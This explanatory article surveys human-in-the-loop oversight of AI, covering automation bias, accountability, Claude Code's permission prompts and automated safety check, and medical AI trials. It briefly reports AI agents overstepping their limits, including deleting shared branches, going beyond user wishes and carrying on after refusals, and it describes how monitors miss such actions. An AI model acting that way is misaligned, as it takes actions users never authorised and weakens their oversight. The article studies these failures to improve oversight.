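# Human-in-the-loop review of AI and proposals to share accountability for AI outputs

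## What human-in-the-loop review is and what it assumes

In human-in-the-loop review, a person must approve each output or action of an AI system before it takes effect. For example, a loan officer signs off a credit decision proposed by software, or a programmer approves a command from an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions. The word "loop" comes from control engineering, where a controller repeatedly measures a process and adjusts it, and the phrase "human in the loop" has long been used in the debate over autonomous weapons. The European Union's AI Act has a related requirement that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively.

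Review has two purposes. The first is to stop errors. The second, which Rahwan's *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) states explicitly, is to ensure that someone bears the consequences if the system does harm, and so has an incentive to minimize mistakes. A reviewer can serve the second purpose without stopping any errors, and much of the dispute over this kind of review comes from that possibility.

### In, on and over the loop

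Suppose a bank uses AI software to decide loan applications. An applicant sends in her payslip, and the software mistakes her monthly pay for her quarterly pay and proposes refusing the loan.

In human-in-the-loop review, a loan officer must approve the refusal letter before it is sent. Under human-on-the-loop monitoring, the software sends the letter itself while an officer watches its decisions and can stop one. Under human-over-the-loop supervision, nobody looks at the application while the software decides it. A credit manager sets limits beforehand (for example, the software may not refuse anyone whose recorded income has halved since last year), then reviews the refusals each month and orders changes.

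Writers use "in the loop" and "on the loop" inconsistently. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish them with a causal test. A person is in the loop if the output would not come about without their action, and on the loop if it would come about anyway but they could have prevented or changed it. An older scale of automation levels treats the two as only one step apart. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. But if the loan officer goes home sick, the letter stays in the queue at level 5 and goes out at level 6.

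Baum and Laux class supervision over the loop as a delayed or anticipatory form of being on the loop. The separate name is still useful because such a supervisor can rarely correct the outcome of the current application. A manager who spots the payslip fault at the end of the month helps later applicants. A bank can have both. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) recommends at least three layers: people who correct single outputs, people who monitor the system's aggregate behaviour and redesign it, and people who enforce legal and contractual duties.

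A person's position is a poor guide to the quality of the check. Baum and Laux point out that someone who clicks "approve" on everything is in the loop but oversees nothing. A well-prepared monitor on the loop may protect the applicant better.

### How much the person can change

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) sorts human-in-the-loop arrangements by how much the person's answers can change the result. It uses the oracle machine from computability theory, the mathematical study of what step-by-step procedures can compute. An oracle machine is a program that can, at certain points, write a question on a separate tape and receive an answer it did not work out itself. In the paper's model, the person is the oracle. A question counts as a "real query" only if the machine can go different ways after it and more than one output is still possible. The person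 may also write a stop symbol, which halts the machine with no output and does not count as one of the possible outputs.

If the machine requests human input but makes no real queries, the person does "trivial monitoring". The machine computes the same function whoever the person is, and the person can only let it finish or stop it. If the machine makes exactly one real query and returns the answer as its output, the person performs an "endpoint action", which corresponds to a many-one reduction. If it makes more than one real query, with no limit fixed in advance, the arrangement is "involved interaction", which corresponds to a Turing reduction.

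At the bank, an officer who can only release the refusal letter or hold it back is a trivial monitor. If she can choose between a refusal, the full loan and a smaller one, she performs an endpoint action. In involved interaction, the software would prompt her for decisions as it worked, such as whether the applicant's postcode should matter or what should stand in for a missing credit history, and its next steps would depend on her replies. Baum and Laux place the first officer in the loop because her signature is compulsory, but Chiodo and colleagues place her on the loop because she adds nothing to the content of the decision. The same disagreement applies to much ordinary approve-or-reject review.

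Habit can also turn one kind of review into another. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held, in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. Chiodo and colleagues read the lender's arrangement as trivial monitoring that appeared to be an endpoint action. The employee formally made the choice but looked only at the score, which a machine could have done as well.

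The mathematics doesn't account for what people can manage. A fixed series of 20 yes-or-no questions is formally equivalent to a single choice among 2^20 (1,048,576) options, but no officer could work through that list. Chiodo and colleagues therefore add five sources of failure in the AI itself, the workflow around it, the interface, the person, and outside pressures such as bad laws. In trivial monitoring, the person is prone to fatigue and may lack the courage or authority to halt the process. An endpoint action concentrates the risk on one moment, so an unclear screen or a late notification can ruin it. Involved interaction gives the person the most power, but biases can accumulate over many exchanges, and the number of exchanges can hide how little each one changed.

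Their clearest example, the April 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris, does not involve AI. The fire detection system sent the monitoring office the word "fire" without an exact location. The employee on duty, who was alone and on his third day, had to phone a guard, who had to climb for six minutes to check the attic. The guard went to the attic of the building next door instead. The employee then phoned his manager, who did not pick up. Nobody called the fire brigade until more than thirty minutes after the first alarm. The process ended with a human check, and nearly everything that went wrong with that check came from the alarm message, the training and the procedure.

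### The five assumptions

Review works as a safeguard only if the reviewer can see the error, has time to look for it, has the authority to refuse, has a reason to refuse, and stays attentive. All of these except time match the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, derive from the aim of reducing risk. They call these conditions epistemic access, causal power, fitting intentions and self-control. They treat time pressure as something that reduces the reviewer's knowledge and, in extreme cases, their power.

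If the loan officer's screen shows only a score and the word "refuse", she cannot see the payslip fault however careful she is. The Global Privacy Assembly (2025), an international forum of data protection authorities, resolved that an overseer needs access to all the information relevant to the decision. Even that may not be enough. Anyone holding the payslip can check whether the software misread it, but if the bank bought the software because it assesses credit risk better than the staff do, the officer has no obvious standard for correcting its assessments. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) called the same position in industrial control rooms "an impossible task".

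Formal authority to intervene may be worth little in practice. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the person's interventions by default. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that fear may also stop operators from intervening, because they dread the consequences if the system later proves right.

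A reviewer's incentive to overrule an AI system depends on the consequences of doing so. An officer who must file a report each time she overrules the software, but not when she agrees with it, has a motive to agree. Sterz and colleagues expect that feeling accountable can make people check more carefully, but can also make them avoid overrides they would struggle to justify.

Human-in-the-loop review assumes that reviewers stay attentive, and this assumption has the longest record of problems. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, and experienced radiologists were affected too. Sterz and colleagues note that it is rational to focus elsewhere when a system is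 nearly always right, so laziness is a poor explanation for this. They add that after a long run without bad consequences, inattention can become what psychologists call "learned carelessness".

Vigilance also declines with time. Citing experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. That finding is about watching, so it applies most directly to on-the-loop monitoring, whereas a loan officer has to act on every file. But Bainbridge also observed that when operators are made to keep a log, the usual remedy, they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Approving the two-hundredth file of the day is probably more like writing down those numbers than like watching a display.

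Bainbridge's "ironies" cover more than attention. Automation takes away the easy parts of a job and leaves the person the parts that the designer could not automate. Skills fade without use, so an operator who has only monitored for years may be a beginner again when she has to take over. The most reliable systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. Bainbridge suspected that the plants of her day were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. A bank whose officers learned to judge credit before the software arrived has the same advantage until those officers leave.

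Review can still work despite these problems. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which operators caught automated errors, and they list remedies such as training on examples of system failure or showing the officer the score only after she has formed her own view. The second remedy takes more of her time, which the bank hoped to save.

### The arithmetic of review

The effect of a check depends on its catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that it stops:

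errors that pass = outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose the bank's software decides 500 applications a day and gets 2% of them wrong, which makes 10 errors. Officers who catch 70% of errors let 3 through, while officers who catch 14% let 8.6 through. At five minutes a file, the bank pays for about 42 hours of review a day at either catch rate, which is more than five full-time officers' work. Each error caught takes about six hours of labour at the higher rate and about 30 at the lower. The bank has to measure the catch rate to know it, as researchers have begun to do with people who approve a coding agent's commands.

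The formula also overstates the benefit of review because it assumes that officers never overturn a correct decision. People do override accurate outputs, either because they distrust the system or because they are overconfident. If the officers wrongly overturn just 1% of the 490 correct decisions, they add 4.9 errors. The total is then 7.9 at the higher catch rate, which is still fewer than the 10 errors the bank would have without review, but 13.5 at the lower rate, which is more.

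The terms also affect one another. If the developer cuts the error rate to 0.2%, one decision a day is wrong and the officers still spend 42 hours reading. Their catch rate will probably drop too, because only one file in 500 now contains an error.

One option is to review fewer decisions. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, a method in which the software returns a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. The decision goes through automatically if the set holds one answer, and a person chooses if it holds several. In some tasks, restricting people to the proposed set made the joint decisions more accurate. If the software returned more than one answer for 50 of the bank's 500 applications, review would take about four hours a day, or the officers could spend far longer on each file. But nobody would review a case where the software returned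 a single wrong answer, which may well happen when it cleanly misreads a payslip.

### Who answers for the error

Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome and bear consequences for it. Liability is the narrower legal duty to pay or be punished for harm. One party can be accountable while another is liable. The loan officer may have to explain the refusal to her manager and lose her bonus, while the bank compensates the applicant. The developer (called the provider in European law) builds the AI system, the deployer uses it in its own work, and the reviewer approves, corrects or rejects its outputs. In the loan example, the bank is the deployer and the officer is the reviewer.

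The problem of many hands is that when many people contribute to an outcome, none may seem answerable for it. The developer's engineers never tested the software on that format of payslip. The bank's purchasing team accepted the accuracy figures without checking them, a manager set a quota of 100 files a day, and the officer clicked "approve". Each did something fairly ordinary, and each can blame someone else. A reviewer's signature seems to solve the problem because it puts one person's name on the decision.

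Whether it is the right name depends on the five assumptions. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for preventing a harm if she had the power to prevent it, knew enough about the situation and was in control of her own actions. By that standard, an officer who saw the payslip and could have refused but did not bother is responsible, while one who saw only a score is not, even if she signed. The bank can also be responsible alongside her. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

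This is why Chiodo and colleagues caution against making the reviewer a scapegoat. She is the easiest person to blame because she handles the decision last, but the failure often began in a design or workflow she could not change. They note that after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the operator behind the wheel faced all the criminal liability. Blaming the reviewer also lets the company avoid dealing with its own part in the failure. They make an exception for reviewers who act maliciously or with serious negligence, but even then they hold the designers responsible for building in controls. The incentive argument still has some force against them, since a reviewer who answers for nothing has less reason to check, but it applies only to errors she could have caught.

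Their own classification raises a further difficulty. An endpoint action leaves a clear record of who chose what. In involved interaction, which they think is the better safeguard, each reply changes what the software does next and each question changes how the person sees the case, so it may be impossible to tell afterwards whose contribution caused the error. For such cases they look to English asbestos law. Workers had breathed in fibres at several employers, and doctors could not show which employer's fibres had caused their cancer, mesothelioma. In 2006 the House of Lords, then the highest UK court, made each employer that had materially increased the risk liable in proportion to the worker's exposure there, so an employer responsible for 30% of the exposure owed 30% of the damages. Within months, Parliament overrode that split for mesothelioma. Under the Compensation Act 2006, a victim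 can claim the whole sum from any one responsible employer, which must then recover the others' shares from them. Either rule could in principle apply to a bank and its software supplier, but the courts could count years of employment, and there is no comparable unit for dividing responsibility for a wrongful refusal between an untested payslip format, a quota and a click.

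## Approving a coding agent's actions in Claude Code

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. A programmer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent works through it by reading files, editing them and running commands on the programmer's computer. In the original mode, Claude Code shows a permission prompt and waits for an answer before it edits a file or runs a command. The programmer can approve the action, refuse it, or approve it and switch off future prompts for commands of that kind. This is a simple form of human-in-the-loop review, repeated dozens or hundreds of times a day.

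The prompts guard against fairly ordinary mistakes. In one example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A programmer who read the command before approving it could have stopped it. But people who answer many prompts stop reading them closely, which is known as approval fatigue.

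On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began replacing the approval prompt with "auto mode" as the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In auto mode, a second AI model judges each potentially risky action before it runs. This model is meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment, taking into account what the user asked for. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the tests used to justify the change.

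### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so an approval did no damage. Anthropic also ran its automated check on the same 1,053 commands.

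The testers stopped 143 of the commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automated check stopped 937, or 89.0%.

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue accounts for few of the misses. If the testers had kept up their early rate throughout, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143 and still missed about 874.

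The fall may also be partly an artefact, because people who click quickly through prompts reach the fiftieth sooner, so the late group may contain more careless people. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random.

### What the second check adds

Anthropic published the two totals and the number of disagreements of each kind. The automated check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused 6 that the check allowed. The remaining cells can be calculated by subtraction.

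| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command could run only when both the tester and the automated check allowed it, the two together would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the automated check alone. Adding the human check would have stopped six more commands across 1,053 sessions, but someone would have had to answer every prompt in every session.

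The testers and the automated check tended to miss the same commands, which made them less effective together. The testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the automated check blocked, but only 5.2% of the 116 that it allowed. If the two sets of misses had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116 instead of 6. Some commands were probably harder than others for both the testers and the software to recognize as harmful.

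The calculation assumes that testers would have behaved the same way with the automated check in place. But people may look at a command even less closely if they know software has already screened it, or more closely if they see only a handful of prompts a day.

### Why people approve

Part of the problem is that an approval prompt shows a command, but the user needs to know its effect. A request to run a project's set-up script looks the same whatever the script contains, so even an attentive user may be unable to tell whether it is safe. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files, some of actual damage and others of demonstrated weaknesses. It attributed 105 of them partly to problems with user review. In 80 the user had chosen to let everything run unprompted, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a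 few reports fall under both headings). People rarely post about sessions in which nothing goes wrong, so these counts cannot show how often review fails, but they are better evidence of how it fails.

Opaque prompts can't fully explain the result, because Anthropic describes the commands in its experiment as clearly dangerous. Habit probably explains more. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, but this is weak evidence of habit because most commands are harmless. If one in 500 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.8%. Users' settings are better evidence. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly any command. About 62% had at some point turned off all prompts or those for shell commands. A quarter of interactive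 sessions began with prompts already off. Many users therefore had no check in place before the automated one.

Programmers describe their own behaviour in much the same way. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Just under half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee thought the prompts defeated the point of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said that, with a task due in three hours, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it.

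Many respondents said they check some requests more carefully than others. About three-quarters (76.6%) said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at anything unexpected. More than half said they would never grant administrator rights. This is a sensible way to handle many prompts, and if people did it reliably, a clearly dangerous command should make them stop. The testers mostly didn't stop, but they were different people from the survey respondents, so the mismatch doesn't show that respondents overstated their caution. Still, the testers' recorded decisions are better evidence of how people behave than the respondents' recollections.

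Salerno and colleagues conclude that software that learns a user's preferences from past answers should not treat repeated approvals as a considered policy. Someone who has clicked "allow" forty times may trust the agent, or may be tired or have a deadline. The software could end up giving the agent standing permission because the user was tired.

Refusals can be ambiguous too. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees turned down several requests from a different coding agent, Codex. The agent eventually stopped asking and carried on with the task, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Users often want the agent to find another approach, but a prompt with only "yes" and "no" doesn't let them distinguish "don't do it like this" from "don't do this at all". Salerno and colleagues recommend offering both kinds of refusal.

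### Refusing a plan and refusing a command

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of single actions, and Anthropic interprets the gap as a sign that users scrutinise plans more closely. That is plausible, but the rejection rate doesn't measure how many faulty plans users catch. A programmer may reject a plan because she prefers a different design, and a plan contains more to disagree with than a command that lists the files in a folder.

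Plans have advantages over commands for a reviewer. A plan typically comes near the start of a task, in ordinary language, before there is any work to throw away. It also concerns what the programmer wants, which she knows better than the agent does. But a command arrives in the middle of other work, often in dense notation, and refusing it holds up a task she wants to finish.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced programmers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The programmers set limits and wrote standing instructions before a task, worked out a plan with the agent, and reviewed the finished code, but they rarely watched the agent while it worked. Many split large jobs into small pieces, which made the results easier to check and left less reason to watch. One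 insisted on reading and approving every line of serious software, because colleagues' decisions would depend on knowing exactly what it did.

Others took shortcuts. Several checked the agent's plan instead of its code, treating a good plan as evidence of good work. Some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, which is only as safe as the tests are thorough. Some trusted the agent when they didn't know the programming language or library. Dhanorkar and colleagues think users will always need such rules of thumb because no one can follow everything an agent does, not because users are lazy. They think researchers should work out which ones are safe.

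Relying on the plan is risky. The user who wanted old branches cleaned up might well have approved a plan that said "delete old branches". The harm would have come later, when the agent chose which branches to delete. Reviewing a plan can reveal that the agent has misunderstood the goal, but not the mistakes it will make while carrying out the plan.

Zhong and colleagues propose putting the main check at the end of the task. They built an experimental filesystem, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The user sees which files the agent altered, deleted or renamed, and can discard all the changes. Some accesses still need permission at the time, because a password leak can't be undone. The agent can also inspect its own changes. In 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the agents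 took the changes to be part of the task, so the changes stayed in the separate area for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) with fewer interruptions.

This deals with the uninformative prompt, since the user judges effects that have already happened instead of guessing at them. It does less about inattention, because someone still has to read the final list, and a tired user may approve a long one with the same quick click.

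### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in actual use. It took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data for training and analysis. An AI model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured the severity of any harm, where 0 meant a fully reversible change to the user's own workspace, 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible damage to a whole company. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so that the analysts could exclude harm the user had requested.

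Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested.

These are real projects with real consequences, which the experiment lacked. But both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't give the risk of an ordinary session and could even rank the two modes wrongly. Suppose programmers ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions and 3,000 of the automatic ones. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 automatic sessions would contain serious harm, so auto mode would be more dangerous despite its lower percentage. If manual sessions were flagged more often instead, auto mode's advantage would be larger than the percentages suggest. Anthropic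 gives neither the number of flagged sessions nor the rate of flagging in each mode.

Users also chose their own mode. A programmer may let the agent run freely on a prototype but keep permission prompts on for work that touches a live system, where a mistake does more damage. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 30.8% of respondents said they take more care over permissions at work than on personal projects. If users chose manual approval for riskier jobs, that alone would produce some of the gap.

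### How much weight the evidence can bear

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to prefer a result that favoured auto mode. It says that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase), and an agent that rarely stops to ask can work unattended for hours. The figures may still be right, since a gap of 75 percentage points among 1,053 testers is too large to be sampling error, and the vendor, not Anthropic, recorded the answers. The doubts are about what the testers' behaviour represents.

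Anthropic calls the participants professional testers and doesn't describe their programming experience. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to know which files mattered. They also lost nothing if they approved a command that would wipe a disk in the test environment, whereas a programmer who does so on their own machine may lose a year's work. These conditions probably made the testers' catch rate lower than that of programmers doing their own work. Other conditions raised it, because the testers knew they were being evaluated and each met a dangerous command within a single session. Most programmers likely meet one far less often, and people tend to find rare targets harder to spot. The published figures aren't enough to determine which effects were larger.

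The experiment also lacks a false-alarm rate, the share of harmless actions that the check wrongly stops. Anthropic earlier reported a rate of 0.4% for 10,000 real actions by its own employees. In March 2026 it also reported that the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

Yan (2026) ran a separate experiment with 113 people who did not work in software, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Each person supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as handling email and booking travel. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven, more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers. They also allowed 94.1% of the 11 necessary actions, so they weren't just refusing everything.

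The conditions made reviewing easier. Each prompt described the action in plain language and included any recipient or sum of money. More than a third of the actions deserved refusal, and the session took about 11 minutes. The overreach was also mild enough that some approvals were reasonable. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. People can evidently refuse an action they understand and care about.

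Results from Yan's other two groups suggest that easy fixes may not work. In one group, an AI model approved 8 of the 18 actions, all harmless, and passed the other 10 to the person, including all 7 that went too far. People blocked 53.9% of the actions that went too far, no better than the group that saw all 18 prompts. The session may have been too short to tire anyone, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from fewer prompts over a working day.

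The third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For each rule they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. They blocked 97 of 245 actions, or 39.6%. Of the 148 that went through, 133 had a person's explicit approval. The comparison is a little weaker for this group because Yan put all the later recruits in it instead of assigning them at random.

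The 13.6% figure measures one kind of review, in which people with little at stake read technical commands mixed in with many harmless ones. Anthropic doesn't generalize it to all human review. It still advises users to check high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business runs on, and it acknowledged in an earlier post that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action.

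The testers caught one dangerous command in seven. The advice to trust people with the most dangerous changes still makes sense if a programmer who expects danger, knows the system and has only three changes to read that week does far better. Yan's results make that plausible, but neither Yan nor Anthropic measured it. Another reason to keep a person there is that someone has to answer for the change, though under Amazon's proposal for end-to-end accountability, a named person would do so without having to approve each step.

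### Whether reviewing wears out the reviewer

A programmer who reviews only the rare, difficult change needs to be good at it, and that skill may be eroding. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". It is a position paper that draws on earlier research and reports no experiment. Passi also co-wrote the interview study with Dhanorkar, so the two papers are not independent.

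Their argument starts with the user having to get her own task done and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than she can read them, so she falls back on quick, habitual judgement. Meanwhile she loses practice, as Bainbridge's control-room operators did. Mitchell and colleagues add that beginners who learn a task with an agent may never acquire the skill.

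Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, though they don't claim to have observed it in a product. Companies use people's reactions to train and evaluate AI systems. If a tired user approves a confident summary that is easy to skim, and the company counts the approval as a success, training favours more summaries of that kind, which make the next user less likely to look closely. Bainbridge's machines could not have produced this loop because they did not learn from their operators. The loop can arise without anyone intending it whenever approval doesn't match correctness, and in Anthropic's experiment the two didn't match 86% of the time.

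The evidence for lasting damage is thinner than the evidence for inattention. The fall from 17% to 5% took place within a session, and a night's sleep might well reverse it. For longer-term effects, the paper relies on studies of automation in other fields, users' own accounts, and early findings such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI model. That last finding is only distantly related to failing to spot a bad command. A programmer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave a more relevant example, having spent quite some time on a change as small as a font size because the agent had written the code. This shows unfamiliarity with one program rather than a loss of general skill, but either would make a reviewer struggle.

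Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing too fast for people to form stable habits. Claude Code's usage figures suggest that people are adapting by turning off the approval prompts.

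Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The paper partly agrees, but notes that an explanation only helps someone with the energy to read it and can increase misplaced trust. It also rejects the idea that better-aligned systems will make oversight unnecessary, because nobody has demonstrated such systems and training them on tired people's approvals would reward the wrong things.

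Auto mode is a harder case for them. It needs only a check that catches more than the person it replaces, not a perfectly aligned agent. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks, but as a supplement to human review and for properties that need no judgement, whereas Anthropic uses its check in place of the person and for judgements about what the user meant. To decide between these positions, someone would have to find out whether a reviewer with proper support can catch a useful share of what the software misses. In Anthropic's experiment, reviewers without that support caught 6 of 116.

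Mitchell and colleagues describe six kinds of support, divided between the developer and the deployer. Developers can add friction at important moments, for instance by asking the user what assumption her approval rests on. They can design the decisions better, by grouping related changes into one approval and interrupting her only for those that need her judgement. They can also monitor the quality of review, for example by checking whether she spends less and less time on each approval while approving just as often.

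Deployers can schedule breaks, rotate the job, and train reviewers to recognise their own fatigue. They can also have reviewers do some of the work without AI, so that they keep the skill. Reviewers should have the right expertise, shouldn't gain from an approval, and shouldn't face output targets that are hard to meet if they read carefully.

These remedies have drawbacks, several of which the paper acknowledges. Early evidence suggests that users dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance. Monitoring how closely people review is a form of workplace surveillance, and a manager could reuse the data in a performance appraisal. Reviewers who know what is measured may also try to score well without reviewing more carefully, for example by leaving a prompt on the screen for several seconds before clicking.

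One way to monitor reviewers is to plant known errors and see whether they catch them. Anthropic's experiment did this once per tester. A company that relies on permission prompts could do the same with its own programmers on its own code to learn their catch rate, which a study of hired testers can't measure. The paper suggests treating a missed error as a cue for a break or retraining, which is kinder than a reprimand.

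Separating the roles is the hardest remedy to apply to a permission prompt, because the person answering the prompt is also the person who wants the task finished, and no redesign of the prompt changes that. A company can have a second programmer review its riskiest changes, which takes up that programmer's time, but someone working alone has nobody else to ask.

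## Doctors checking AI in a heart-sound trial and a breast-screening trial

Doctors who check an AI system's diagnoses are a better test of human review than hired testers reading commands, because the doctors have trained for years in the task. In a randomised German trial on heart sounds, doctors became less accurate as an AI system got worse, and most didn't notice the change. By contrast, in a randomised Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists who worked with AI found more cancers than those who worked without it, and did little more than half as much mammogram reading.

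### Heart sounds and a failing AI system

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The paper calls them physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. The others were 19 residents, who practise under supervision, and 11 experienced doctors.

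The researchers told participants in the instructions that the AI system was 96% accurate. Participants then worked through 40 recordings in four blocks of ten. The researchers had set the AI's recommendations by hand so that nine were right in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the visual trace of a different recording, as a further clue that something had gone wrong.

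Participants classified 81.5% of the recordings correctly in the first block and 58.3% in the last. In the second and third blocks, their accuracy was above the AI's 60% and 50% but below what participants achieved without its advice. Since every recommendation in the last block was wrong, 58.3% is also the catch rate there. That is close to the 59.6% in Yan's experiment with the simulated assistant, but it is a much weaker result because the heart-sound task had only two possible answers, so tossing a coin would have rejected half of the wrong recommendations.

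Afterwards, 6 of the 48 reported that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked explicitly about changes in the system, the number rose to 18. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale.

The decline in the AI's accuracy was harder to spot than it sounds. A doctor who is right three times in four without help, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, would disagree with it on about 3 of the 10 recordings in the first block, 4.5 in the second, 5 in the third and 7.5 in the fourth. The drop from 90% to 60% accuracy would add only one or two disagreements, and the procedure never showed doctors which answer was right.

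The advertised accuracy would also lead her to misjudge who is right when she and the AI disagree. If the AI is right 96% of the time and she is right 75% of the time, the odds are 8 to 1 in the AI's favour (0.96 × 0.25 against 0.04 × 0.75). At the AI's true accuracy of 60% in the second block, the odds are 2 to 1 in her favour. A doctor who deferred to the AI may therefore have reasoned sensibly from an accuracy figure that was no longer true.

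The participants' confidence ratings fit this explanation. Those who gave a first answer before seeing the AI's recommendation grew less confident in their first answers over successive blocks, although the answers got no worse. Their confidence also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that these participants doubted their own judgement instead of the system. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, likewise report that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI system's suggestions.

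Schlicker and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their trial. It took place in a quiet room, with a single diagnostic task and no patient to examine. The AI's accuracy fell quickly and always in the same order, so the order itself may have affected the results. They also can't separate the effect of the wrong advice in the last block from that of the mismatched traces. They expect real malfunctions to be subtler and real doctors to be more tired and rushed, which would make errors harder to catch. But a doctor in a clinic can also use the patient's other signs. They found no effect of experience, but a trial with only 11 experienced doctors could easily have missed such an effect.

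### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. Sterz and colleagues list this as a remedy for automation bias, and the researchers expected it to help. In the last block, the participants who judged first got 52.1% correct, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's recommendation first.

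These results suggest that judging first didn't protect anyone, but they are too weak to show that it does harm. Each group had only 24 people, whose scores varied widely, and the published figures imply a standard error of about 7 points on the 12.5-point gap. The pattern across the four blocks differed between the groups (p = 0.037), but their overall accuracy was about the same.

The group that judged first also provides the clearest evidence of the effect of the AI's advice, because the researchers had each person's answers from before and after it. The first answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the earlier ones, even with the mismatched traces, so the mismatch alone doesn't explain the low final scores. In the last block the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so it disagreed with doctors only when they were right. Every doctor who switched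 to the AI's answer in that block therefore replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

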